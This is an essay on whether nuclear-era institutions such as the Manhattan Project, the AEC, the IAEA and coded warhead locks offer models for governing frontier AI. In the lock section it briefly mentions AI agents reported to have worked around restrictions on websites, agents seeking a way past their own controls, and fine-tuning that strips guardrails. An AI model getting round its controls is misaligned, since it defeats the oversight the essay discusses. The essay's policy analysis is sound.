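# Nuclear-Era Institutions as Models for Governing AI

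## The nuclear institutions and why AI is compared with them

Nuclear-era institutions are the agencies, laboratories, laws and treaties that governments set up from 1942 onward to build atomic weapons, keep their design secret and control nuclear material. The ones cited most often in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) are American, because the United States built the first bombs. The main exception is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. In recent years politicians, AI executives and scholars have proposed AI versions of several of these institutions. Some proposals would have the US government pay to develop more powerful AI quickly, while others would give inspectors a say in how powerful AI may become.

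### Fission and why the bomb needed large plants

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed in Berlin in December 1938 that the nucleus of a uranium atom can split when a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes it. This splitting, called fission, releases a large amount of energy from a small amount of material. Experiments and calculations had indicated by March 1939 that each fission also frees two or three neutrons, according to Quist's history of American secrecy rules, *Security Classification of Information*. If two of those neutrons split two more nuclei, the number of fissions doubles at every step. About eighty doublings split roughly a kilogram of uranium in about a millionth of a second. Many physicists saw at once that such a chain reaction might make a bomb.

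The obstacle to building a bomb was obtaining the material. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. The two are chemically alike and differ in mass by little more than 1%, so separating them took enormous plants. The other option was plutonium, which barely exists in nature. A nuclear reactor makes it by bombarding uranium-238 with neutrons, and a chemical plant then extracts it from the intensely radioactive fuel. The Nagasaki bomb held only about six kilograms of it. The wartime programme pursued both options, building separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and reactors at Hanford in Washington State. A country that wanted a bomb therefore needed uranium ore, a great deal of electricity or a reactor, and industrial sites that are hard to hide. Later efforts to control the bomb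 concentrated on those materials and sites.

### The institutions from 1942 to 2000

The US government was slow to take up nuclear research. A small advisory committee on uranium began work in October 1939, and the research stayed with civilian scientists for two years. On 9 October 1941 President Roosevelt decided to speed it up, and the Army took responsibility for it on 17 June 1942. The Army's Corps of Engineers ran the work as the Manhattan Project. Quist notes that few people, even at the highest levels of government, knew the project's purpose until the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

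After the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946. It transferred every aspect of atomic energy from the Army to a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Act also created Restricted Data, a legal category of nuclear information that is secret unless the government releases it.

| Year | Institution or law | What it did |
|---|---|---|
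| 1942 | Manhattan Project | Built the first atomic bombs under Army command |
| 1946 | Atomic Energy Act | Put atomic energy under civilian control and made most information about it secret by law |
| 1947 | Atomic Energy Commission | Owned and ran the weapons programme, its plants and its laboratories; after a new Act in 1954, also licensed private reactors |
| 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency | Promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons |
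| 1975 | Division of the AEC | Gave licensing and inspection to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and weapons to a separate energy research agency |
| 1977 | Department of Energy | Absorbed that research agency, and with it the laboratories and the weapons work |
| 2000 | National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Manages the weapons programme as a partly separate agency inside the Department of Energy |

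The 1975 division of the AEC responded to complaints about a conflict of interest. The agency both promoted nuclear power and judged whether each plant was safe, and critics held that one agency could not do both honestly. Congress created the NNSA, by contrast, after a scandal over suspected Chinese espionage at the weapons laboratories in the late 1990s.

All the bodies these changes created still exist, except the short-lived research agency. The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories. The government owns these permanent research sites, and a university or company manages most of them. Los Alamos, where wartime scientists designed the bomb, belongs to the NNSA's side of the department. Oak Ridge National Laboratory now belongs to the department's Office of Science and does mostly open research. The NRC licenses and inspects civilian plants.

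The IAEA arose from "deep fears and expectations", according to an account quoted in International Business Times's *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*. Its two tasks, promoting nuclear technology and checking how it is used, reflect both. In 2025, the agency made nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks in 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

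### Frontier AI, weights and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some writers include potential danger in the definition, as Hatz (2025) does in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which applies the term to highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities. The difference matters when drafting a rule that applies only to "frontier" systems, because the first definition always covers some models, even if none of them is potentially dangerous.

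In December 2026, the strongest AI models available to the public come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese companies make the best models that anyone can download, which are some months behind. Commercial developers own the technology, whereas in 1945 the US government owned the bomb, the plants and the design.

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers gradually until the model does its tasks well. The weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model on suitable machines without repeating the training. Stealing weights therefore differs from stealing a bomb design, because a thief with the design still needs plutonium to build the bomb.

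Training compute is the number of computing operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates it as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks to perform. Proposals for regulation often set their thresholds in compute because a regulator can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until training is at least partly done.

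Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, and superintelligence means something well beyond that. The US government now uses the second term differently. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government use with "Super Intelligence", which covers AI of every kind. In a federal document from late 2026, "super intelligence" may therefore refer to a chatbot rather than to the machines, not yet built, that academic papers mean by the word.

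### Who makes the comparison

People have compared AI with dozens of things, including electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) says the nuclear comparison has prevailed over the others and is "now ubiquitous" in government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. Gibbons criticizes where the comparison leads, which makes this assessment of its reach more useful than an enthusiast's would be.

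The best-known official use of the Manhattan Project comparison is the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Congress set up this advisory commission, which runs no programmes of its own, in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China. All 12 members voted to submit the report, which recommends that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defines AGI loosely, first as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then with the much stronger condition that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

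The commission's listed steps resemble the Manhattan Project less than the name suggests. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in US defence procurement, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to go through "contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch.

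Energy Secretary Chris Wright adopted the phrase on 28 February 2025, during a visit to Oak Ridge. The Tennessee radio station WPLN quoted him as saying, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2." He added that the United States had to win this race as it had won the earlier one. The official statement in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) uses "a new Manhattan Project" instead.

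Wright had come to launch a one-day session in which more than 1,000 scientists from nine national laboratories tried out frontier models on their own research problems. OpenAI co-hosted it, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* also lists Anthropic as a participant. WPLN's report focuses on a different plan, to develop nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI. So within four months, one official body had used the name for a race to AGI carried out through contracts, and another had used the same name for a mixture of laboratory research, company partnerships and electricity supply. The department has since brought much of its AI work for science into a programme called the Genesis Mission.

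Scholars called for an AI version of the IAEA before the industry did. Simon Chesterman proposed an international AI agency on that model in 2021, in a work that Hatz counts among those that draw on the nuclear example. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the leaders of OpenAI, published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They foresaw a need for "something like an IAEA" for any effort above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers comply with safety standards, and restrict how widely they deploy a model and how they secure it. They expected companies to adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily first, and individual countries to follow. They wanted models below the threshold to stay free of licences and audits. Altman repeated the call at a summit in February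 2026, while also warning against a dangerous centralisation of AI, Outlook India reported in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea within weeks of the OpenAI post. In June 2023, he said that a new UN agency for AI would be welcome and offered the IAEA as a model, describing it as knowledge-based with some regulatory powers (Fortune, 2023). The following month, at the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, he added the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as models in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023). The aviation organisation sets technical standards that member states apply themselves, while the climate panel assesses published science and does not carry out inspections.

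The same speech gave three reasons AI is hard to govern. Powerful models are already available to the public, private companies lead the field to an extent seen in few other strategic technologies, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace".

By late 2026 Secretary-General Guterres was speaking in more general terms. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November he urged governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Xinhua's account, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), does not mention the IAEA. The nuclear comparison is still used at the UN, however. In September a candidate for Guterres's post had called for AI regulation similar to that of nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate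 for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

Scholars have also compared AI with nuclear technology, some of them before politicians did. Hatz found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record and sorted them by problem: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and safety regulation at home. Hatz also points out that important AI rules draw little on the nuclear example. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, builds on product safety law.

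### Three things people mean

Some people compare AI with nuclear technology without proposing an institution. Journalists liken AI executives to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, and strategists borrow the theory of deterrence. Those who do want to copy a nuclear-era arrangement nearly always choose a crash programme, a system of laboratories and secrecy, or a regime of control.

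A crash programme is a temporary effort in which a government concentrates money, people and priority on one technical goal, usually to reach it before a rival. It is designed for speed and succeeds if the technology works. The standard example is the Manhattan Project between 1942 and 1945, and the commission's 2024 recommendation was for a programme of this kind.

The crash programme left behind a system of laboratories and secrecy that has no end date. It consists of the permanent national laboratories, the contractors who run them, the security checks on their staff and the law on Restricted Data. Anyone who proposes a national laboratory for AI, or background checks for people with access to a company's model weights, is copying this peacetime system, even if the proposal is named after the Manhattan Project. Wright's day at Oak Ridge fits this system better than it fits the wartime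 race.

Under a regime of control, an outside body enforces rules on whoever holds the technology. The NRC does this within the United States by licensing and inspecting power plants. The IAEA does it between countries through safeguards, its system of accounts, seals, cameras and inspections. OpenAI's leaders and Guterres had this kind of regime in mind, and their proposals would slow AI down in some circumstances.

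Real proposals mix these. *Governance of superintelligence* suggests an inspectorate, but also that major governments might set up a joint project for existing AI efforts to join, or agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. The nuclear institutions were mixed too. From the mid-1950s until it was split up, the AEC built weapons quickly, ran the laboratories, guarded the secrets and licensed private reactors, so a call for "an AEC for AI" could mean any of the three.

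## How to test whether a nuclear arrangement would work for AI

Nobody can copy an institution as mixed as the AEC wholesale. A legislator has to pick out one arrangement, such as the licensing of private reactors, and ask whether it would do the same job for AI. Much of the published debate passes over that question. Enthusiasts list what the two technologies have in common and critics list what they do not, but neither list can settle whether a particular rule would work. Five steps get closer to an answer:

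1. Name the function the arrangement served.
2. List the conditions that let it work.
3. Check each condition against AI.
4. Read the arrangement's record, failures included.
5. Decide whether to copy it, adapt it or treat it as a warning.

Naming the function can be hard because one word can cover two jobs. The nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda writes in *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), a newsletter post written with James McKeon, that people who want to borrow nuclear "verification" for AI often mix up two practices. IAEA safeguards apply inside a country, to its civilian programme. Arms control verification lets the parties to an agreement judge whether the others are keeping to it. For AI, following the IAEA's practice could mean monitoring how companies in a country use their computing power, while following the arms control practice could mean that the United States and China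 check each other's compliance with a limit both have accepted. The two would need different legal powers and different kinds of access.

An arrangement may also have served purposes its founders did not state. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal, which led to the IAEA, had the stated aims of sharing civilian nuclear technology and limiting the spread of weapons. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it was also an attempt to make nuclear technology acceptable despite its risks and to draw public attention away from the bomb. An AI arrangement that copies only the stated aims may leave out what persuaded governments to join.

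Asking what would have broken a nuclear arrangement helps identify the conditions it depended on. Some are physical, such as the scarcity of bomb material, but political conditions matter at least as much. Panda grants that the available technology limited nuclear verification, but says the main obstacles were political, both domestic and international.

An analyst checking whether a condition holds for AI has to specify which AI systems are meant, because it may hold for a model that a company keeps on its own servers but fail for one that anyone can download. The analyst also has to date the answer, since a condition that fails this year may hold after a change in the law or in chip design.

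It makes sense to copy a nuclear arrangement when all the conditions that mattered to its success also hold for AI. It makes sense to adapt one when a condition is missing but something else can replace it, and the arrangement's function is still worth having. An arrangement is a warning if it failed for a reason that also applies to AI, or if it worked only because of a condition that AI lacks and nothing can replace.

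### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Hatz argues that critics who list differences between nuclear technology and AI misunderstand what the comparison is for. The argument rests on Hatz's review of 43 works. Hatz searched two databases of scholarly articles, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA", then followed up reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI and draw explicitly on nuclear technology, its governance or the Cold War around it. Hatz excluded works that discussed the comparison without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed applying existing treaties or law to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

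The four problem areas yielded different kinds of lesson. Studies of the early years, from the discovery of fission to the first plans for international control, offer mostly cautionary lessons. Studies of strategy borrow theory from other fields. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined ideas from arms races and patent competition, and found that investment in safety can raise overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A recurring problem in work on international institutions is that software is difficult to check. Work on domestic safety regulation is newer and more hopeful, and covers practical measures such as making developers show that a risk stays below a set limit or making operators insure against accidents.

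Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even when nobody could copy the nuclear institution for AI. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, and warnings about what will not work. It also provides bolder options, because serious people once proposed giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.

The defence is right that a difference can be the lesson, because learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI saves somebody from trying it. But each of the three uses still depends on some similarity. Warnings are one example. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is in the review, hold that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control, because it saw the plan as a way to cement American dominance. That failure warns against an American plan for AI only if China would see the plan the same way. It may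 well, but this is a claim that the politics are alike, and it needs evidence.

Borrowed concepts also depend on conditions that may not hold for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that discouraged nuclear attack, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In their proposal, no state would dash for superintelligence because rivals could attack the infrastructure it needs. Under nuclear deterrence, a state could wait to retaliate until there was an attack, which everyone would notice. Under the AI version, a state must notice a rival's dash before it succeeds, and an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point expresses doubt that either side's intelligence services could tell when a dash was under way.

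The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of nuclear weapons to Churchill and Roosevelt before the first bomb test. This is evidence that leaders can be willing to hear such a bold idea, but not that it would work. Nuclear history also makes other bold options easier to propose for AI, including both an international monopoly and a secret race to AGI.

Hatz excluded works that drew no recommendations or did not study a nuclear case closely. The review can therefore show how scholars use the comparison when they find it fruitful, but not how often the comparison misleads people or whether any of the 43 works improved a policy.

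### Arguing from a single history

Hatz cites Zaidi and Dafoe on the problem of drawing lessons from a single nuclear age and on possible bias in the surviving record. Hatz also cites Ord on the missing counterfactuals, since nobody can rerun the 1940s without the Manhattan Project. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence, treaties, inspections, habit and luck may all have contributed, but nobody can tell from the record with confidence how much each one mattered. This uncertainty is a reason to be suspicious of any proposal whose main argument is that its nuclear model "worked".

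One approach is to compare cases within the nuclear record, such as countries or decades in which an arrangement took hold and others in which it did not. Another is to study arrangements from other fields. Klyman and Piliero's *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) recommends agreements that restrain behaviour where nobody can contain the technology. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property by hacking, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means to do so. The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement limits dangerous manoeuvres but not the ships themselves, which has helped it to last as naval technology changed. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) favours standards bodies and regulators such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug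 Administration.

These comparisons should be tested with the same five steps. Klyman and Piliero mention a Cambridge list of 55 analogies for AI, and someone with that many options can usually find one that favours the policy they already wanted.

### How AI differs from nuclear technology

Critics of the comparison most often point out that AI is general-purpose. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and that nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use is in weapons, whereas most uses of AI, even in armed forces, are likely to be for purposes other than weapons. Restricting AI would therefore mean giving up far more benefits. Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United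 States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this distinction. AI models have no separate military mode, so the same system that helps a chemist design a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

Röhrlich replies that the nuclear line was never so clear. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreement about where it was. Governments, lawyers and engineers negotiated the thresholds over years, and states adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones. The technical facts support her view, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. France also extracts plutonium from spent fuel for civilian reactors, so Klyman and Piliero go too far when they say extracting plutonium has no peaceful purpose.

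Nuclear negotiators could agree on a percentage of enrichment or a number of kilograms, and inspectors could then check it with instruments. Governments could negotiate a limit for AI too, but they would first need a quantity that tracks danger about as well as enrichment does. Training compute is the leading candidate, though it tracks danger less closely than enrichment does.

Private companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. The historian Adam Tooze thinks this private lead matters more than anything about the technology. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project", 2026), the Arabic version of a Financial Times column, he traces AI to the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. Technology companies first funded it with their own cash, and the race to AGI has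 since tied it to Wall Street. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, was a model of state industrial policy.

Tooze acknowledges that private interests played a part in the nuclear business. The Brookings Institution estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, and contractors who received much of it worked to keep Washington alarmed. But the government was the customer and decided what to build. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn of existential danger and ask for regulation, people immediately suspect them of protecting their market position. A nuclear arrangement that relied on government ownership would therefore work for AI only if the government first gained powers over companies that it did not need over its own plants. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026)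 argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks, and harder, as it was with nuclear weapons.

A model's weights can be copied, and a company may choose to publish them. Klyman and Piliero point out that moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border is hard to hide, while little can stop a model from spreading after its developer releases it. LaRoche and Panda, in a Foreign Affairs essay that Gibbons quotes, find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". AI Frontiers adds that companies often profit from making models widely available, and that no AI input, including chips, is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium.

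The effects of AI are also gradual. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and having even an old, crude one changes how other states treat that state. AI Frontiers compares AI to engines or electricity, whose value rises with performance. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), likens the harm from AI more to the uncertain chain of disruptions in a nuclear winter than to the sudden destruction of a nuclear war.

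Gradual effects make a threshold hard to see. The Modern War Institute essay recounts that after the first Soviet test in 1949, British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the result. Nothing like those filters exists for a new AI capability. AI Frontiers, one of the critics, accepts that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, in which case AI would have a threshold. It called the idea ambiguous and unproven in mid-2025, but a planner who thinks it likely should give this difference between AI and nuclear weapons less weight.

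People also disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hatz reports that several scholars, including Bodini and Chesterman, think AI lacks the worldwide agreement on danger that followed Hiroshima. Röhrlich considers this account too simple. More than a decade passed between the end of the war and the first international nuclear authority, and several participants in the early debates believed they could not stop the bomb from spreading. Tooze also corrects the account, pointing out that the bombs of 1945 could destroy cities, but a threat to humanity as a whole came only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. So governments began building nuclear institutions while they still disagreed about the danger and while it was still growing. The lack of agreement on AI is an obstacle, but the nuclear history does not show that agreement must come first.

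Another common objection is that AI develops faster than institutions respond, a point Hausenloy and Dennis stress in one of the works Hatz reviews. But nuclear technology also developed quickly, going from the discovery of fission to Hiroshima in under seven years. The stronger version of the objection is that a limit on compute becomes outdated quickly, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of AI performance. A limit on kilograms of plutonium lasts longer because physics roughly fixes how much a given bomb design needs.

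The last difference, that an AI system may act on its own, has the fewest nuclear precedents. The Modern War Institute essay argues that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Even the doomsday machine that people feared in the Cold War was a crude device with no aims of its own.

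The table turns these differences into conditions for step three, with the arrangements that depended most on each.

| Condition | Nuclear arrangements that relied on it | Does it hold for AI in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone needs a scarce material | Safeguards, export controls | Partly. Advanced chips are scarce, but developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer |
| The government owns the technology | Manhattan Project, weapons laboratories | No. Companies own the leading models |
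| A thief with the secret still lacks the product | Protection of bomb designs | No. A thief with the weights has the model |
| Inspectors can measure the line between permitted and forbidden use | Safeguards, fuel supply agreements | Not yet. Compute is a rough substitute |
| Rivals can see when someone crosses a threshold | Test detection, deterrence | Doubtful |
| Limits stay meaningful for years | Safeguards, reactor licensing | Only if someone updates them often |
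| The technology has no aims of its own | Locks, guards, chains of command | Less and less, as companies give models more freedom to act |

No nuclear arrangement needed all seven conditions, and some did not need a scarce material. NRC reactor licensing does not depend on uranium being scarce, and a background check on a weapons designer works the same way whether or not plutonium is. Such arrangements have to be tested for AI on other conditions. The AI Frontiers critique therefore overreaches when it concludes that AI governance based on nuclear frameworks in general is unlikely to succeed. Its argument is about the non-proliferation regime, which it describes as a cartel for nuclear materials that works only if its members control something nobody else can get. It argues with some force that AI offers no such thing.

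### A worked example: coded locks on warheads

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear warhead. The warhead will not arm without the right code, and later versions of the lock disable the warhead after several wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 for American warheads in Europe, where allied forces would have delivered some of them. US officials later wanted the Soviet Union to have similar protection. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who says the United States must find with its competitors "the permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that each side would want the other to use.

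The lock was meant to prevent a soldier, an ally or a thief who held the warhead from setting it off. It did not restrain the president, who alone can order a US nuclear launch. Gibbons compares this with the power of the heads of AI companies, who can each decide alone whether to release a model that others might use to harm millions. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. An AI company that copied the American lock exactly would protect its model against thieves and rogue employees but would not limit the chief executive's power. Sharing the lock with Moscow was meant to make an unauthorised Soviet launch less likely.

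The lock worked because it was deep enough in the warhead to be hard to remove, someone other than the crew held the codes, and nobody could copy the warhead without the lock. The Americans could share it with a rival only if it made the rival's weapons safer without making them more powerful, and if they could explain it without revealing how their own warheads worked.

A model on a company's servers meets the conditions for the lock fairly well. The company can check who is asking, refuse a request and cut off a user, and the user has no access to the weights. A model that people can download fails these conditions. Klyman and Piliero note that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data, removes the usual guardrails easily and cheaply. An AI agent raises a problem that warheads did not, because it might look for a way past its own lock. In 2026, companies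 reported agents that had worked around restrictions on real websites.

The conditions for sharing are harder to meet because much safety research also makes models more useful, and explaining a method can reveal secrets. A model that follows instructions reliably, for example, is a better product and a better military tool. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) assesses the risks of cooperation separately for four research areas. It warns that testing whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involves sensitive security information, which could leak to the other side.

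Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study compares cases in which the United States did and did not manage to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, the outcome depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. A country can share a simple device by explaining its principle, as American officials did openly with the early locks in the 1960s. More complex technology required specialists from both countries to work together closely, which risked exposing each side's secrets. American and Chinese specialists exchanged nuclear security techniques from 1994 to 1999, and the exchange ended amid the same espionage scandal that led Congress to create the NNSA. A similar exchange with Russia ran from 1994 to 2005.

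Ding's cases are few and differ in more than complexity and trust, so the finding is more useful for spotting trouble than for predicting success. It does cast doubt on the common assumption that rivals will share a safety technology whenever both would gain from it. There is also a dispute about whether people properly used codes like the lock's. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had for years set the launch codes of Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force denies this.

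The lock is worth adapting for models that stay on company servers. If the worry is about one person's power, the most dangerous uses could also require a second key-holder outside the company. An agent's permissions need a control that the agent cannot change. A government that wants to prevent a use of a downloadable model has to act before release, because it cannot count on a guardrail afterwards. The United States could publish simple safety principles now, as it did with the early locks, without waiting for trust between rivals. An exchange that requires Chinese and American engineers to open their systems to each other would need a good deal of trust first, and the 1999 rupture is a reason to plan for what happens if the exchange breaks down.

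## Whether to run a government crash programme

The Manhattan Project aimed to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, and the government accepted waste and risk for the sake of speed. Copying it for AI makes sense if a government could speed up work that companies are not already doing about as fast as they can. Otherwise the government needs a reason other than speed to take over.

### How the Army built a bomb in three years

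Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had supervised the building of the Pentagon, took command of the Manhattan Project in September 1942 and approved the purchase of the Oak Ridge site within days. He controlled the money, the sites and the security. He chose Oppenheimer to design the bomb, and Los Alamos opened in spring 1943. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Army's role as enabling. Army engineers, military police and counterintelligence units built and secured the places where the scientists worked, and CSIS wants the Army to do the same for AI.

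Companies ran the Manhattan Project's plants. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, because its directors did not want to be accused of profiting from the bomb. At Oak Ridge, Union Carbide operated the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, and Tennessee Eastman operated the electromagnetic plant, Y-12. The companies' experience mattered at Hanford, where the first large reactor shut down soon after it started in September 1944 because fission was producing xenon, which absorbs neutrons. DuPont's engineers had put in about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for, and filling them overcame the xenon.

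Nobody knew in 1942 which way of making bomb material would work, so Groves paid for work on plutonium and uranium at the same time. "There were a number of ways we thought this could be done", he wrote of separating uranium, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025), and he narrowed them to two. The electromagnetic process bent beams of uranium with magnets, and the lighter isotope curved more tightly. Gaseous diffusion forced uranium gas through barriers with microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules passed through slightly faster. Copper was so scarce that the Treasury lent more than 14,000 tons of silver for the magnet coils. When both plants fell behind, Groves added a thermal diffusion plant, and by 1945 all three worked in series, each enriching the uranium a little further.

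Los Alamos also needed a second option. In 1944 its physicists found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the planned design, a gun that fired one piece of plutonium into another. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, a design that uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium. A small group there had been studying implosion since 1943.

Groves could also get scarce goods ahead of other buyers. Within days of taking over, he won the right to use the AAA priority rating, the highest in the war economy. He promised to keep it for emergencies, and routine orders went out under a lower rating. The modern equivalent is the DX rating, which the U.S.-China commission wants for AI supplies.

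All this money sped up the work because physicists already knew roughly what to build. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that research on AGI may reach a similar point, after which a Manhattan-like effort could greatly shorten the remaining work. Governments that think they have reached that point may suddenly become less open and less willing to cooperate. Groves's team could confirm that it had finished by detonating a bomb. AI companies in 2026 have methods that keep producing stronger models, but they have no agreed description of the finished product, and the commission's definition of AGI is too loose to supply one.

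### What it cost, and what AI costs now

The Manhattan Project spent far more on producing fissile material than on designing the bomb. It had spent about $1.89 billion by the end of 1945. The table follows the breakdown in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Site or item | Cost to end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
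| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research, overhead and heavy water | $134 million | 7% |

The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at about 129,000 in June 1944. Roughly two-thirds were construction workers, and only a couple of thousand people worked at Los Alamos. Turnover was so high that around half a million people worked on the project at some point.

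Most of the cost of AI also goes into facilities. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, estimates that building a computing cluster costs about ten times as much as a frontier training run on it (Belfield, 2024, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). But a government that built an AI equivalent of Oak Ridge would be spending most of its money to produce model weights, which a thief could carry away.

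The project's $1.89 billion cost converts to different amounts in today's money depending on the measure. The historian Alex Wellerstein prefers the GDP deflator, which tracks prices across the whole economy, because atomic bombs are not consumer goods (Wellerstein 2011, *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*). The deflator has risen about fifteenfold since 1945, so the project cost about $28 billion in 2026 dollars. Adjusting for consumer prices gives about $35 billion. Both figures understate the burden, because the economy was much smaller in 1945. The total cost equalled about 0.8% of that year's GDP, and the same share in 2026 would be around $265 billion. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, puts spending in the peak year alone at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion in the economy of 2025.

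Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its stock offering on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is nearly three times the Manhattan Project's total cost in 2026 prices, and about two-thirds of Berg and Ho's figure for the peak year. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93% of it from data centres, Xinhua reported the same month. The comparison is loose because Nvidia sells worldwide and many of its chips run existing models for customers. Even so, with this much private money in AI, a government programme as large as the Manhattan Project would not change much by itself.

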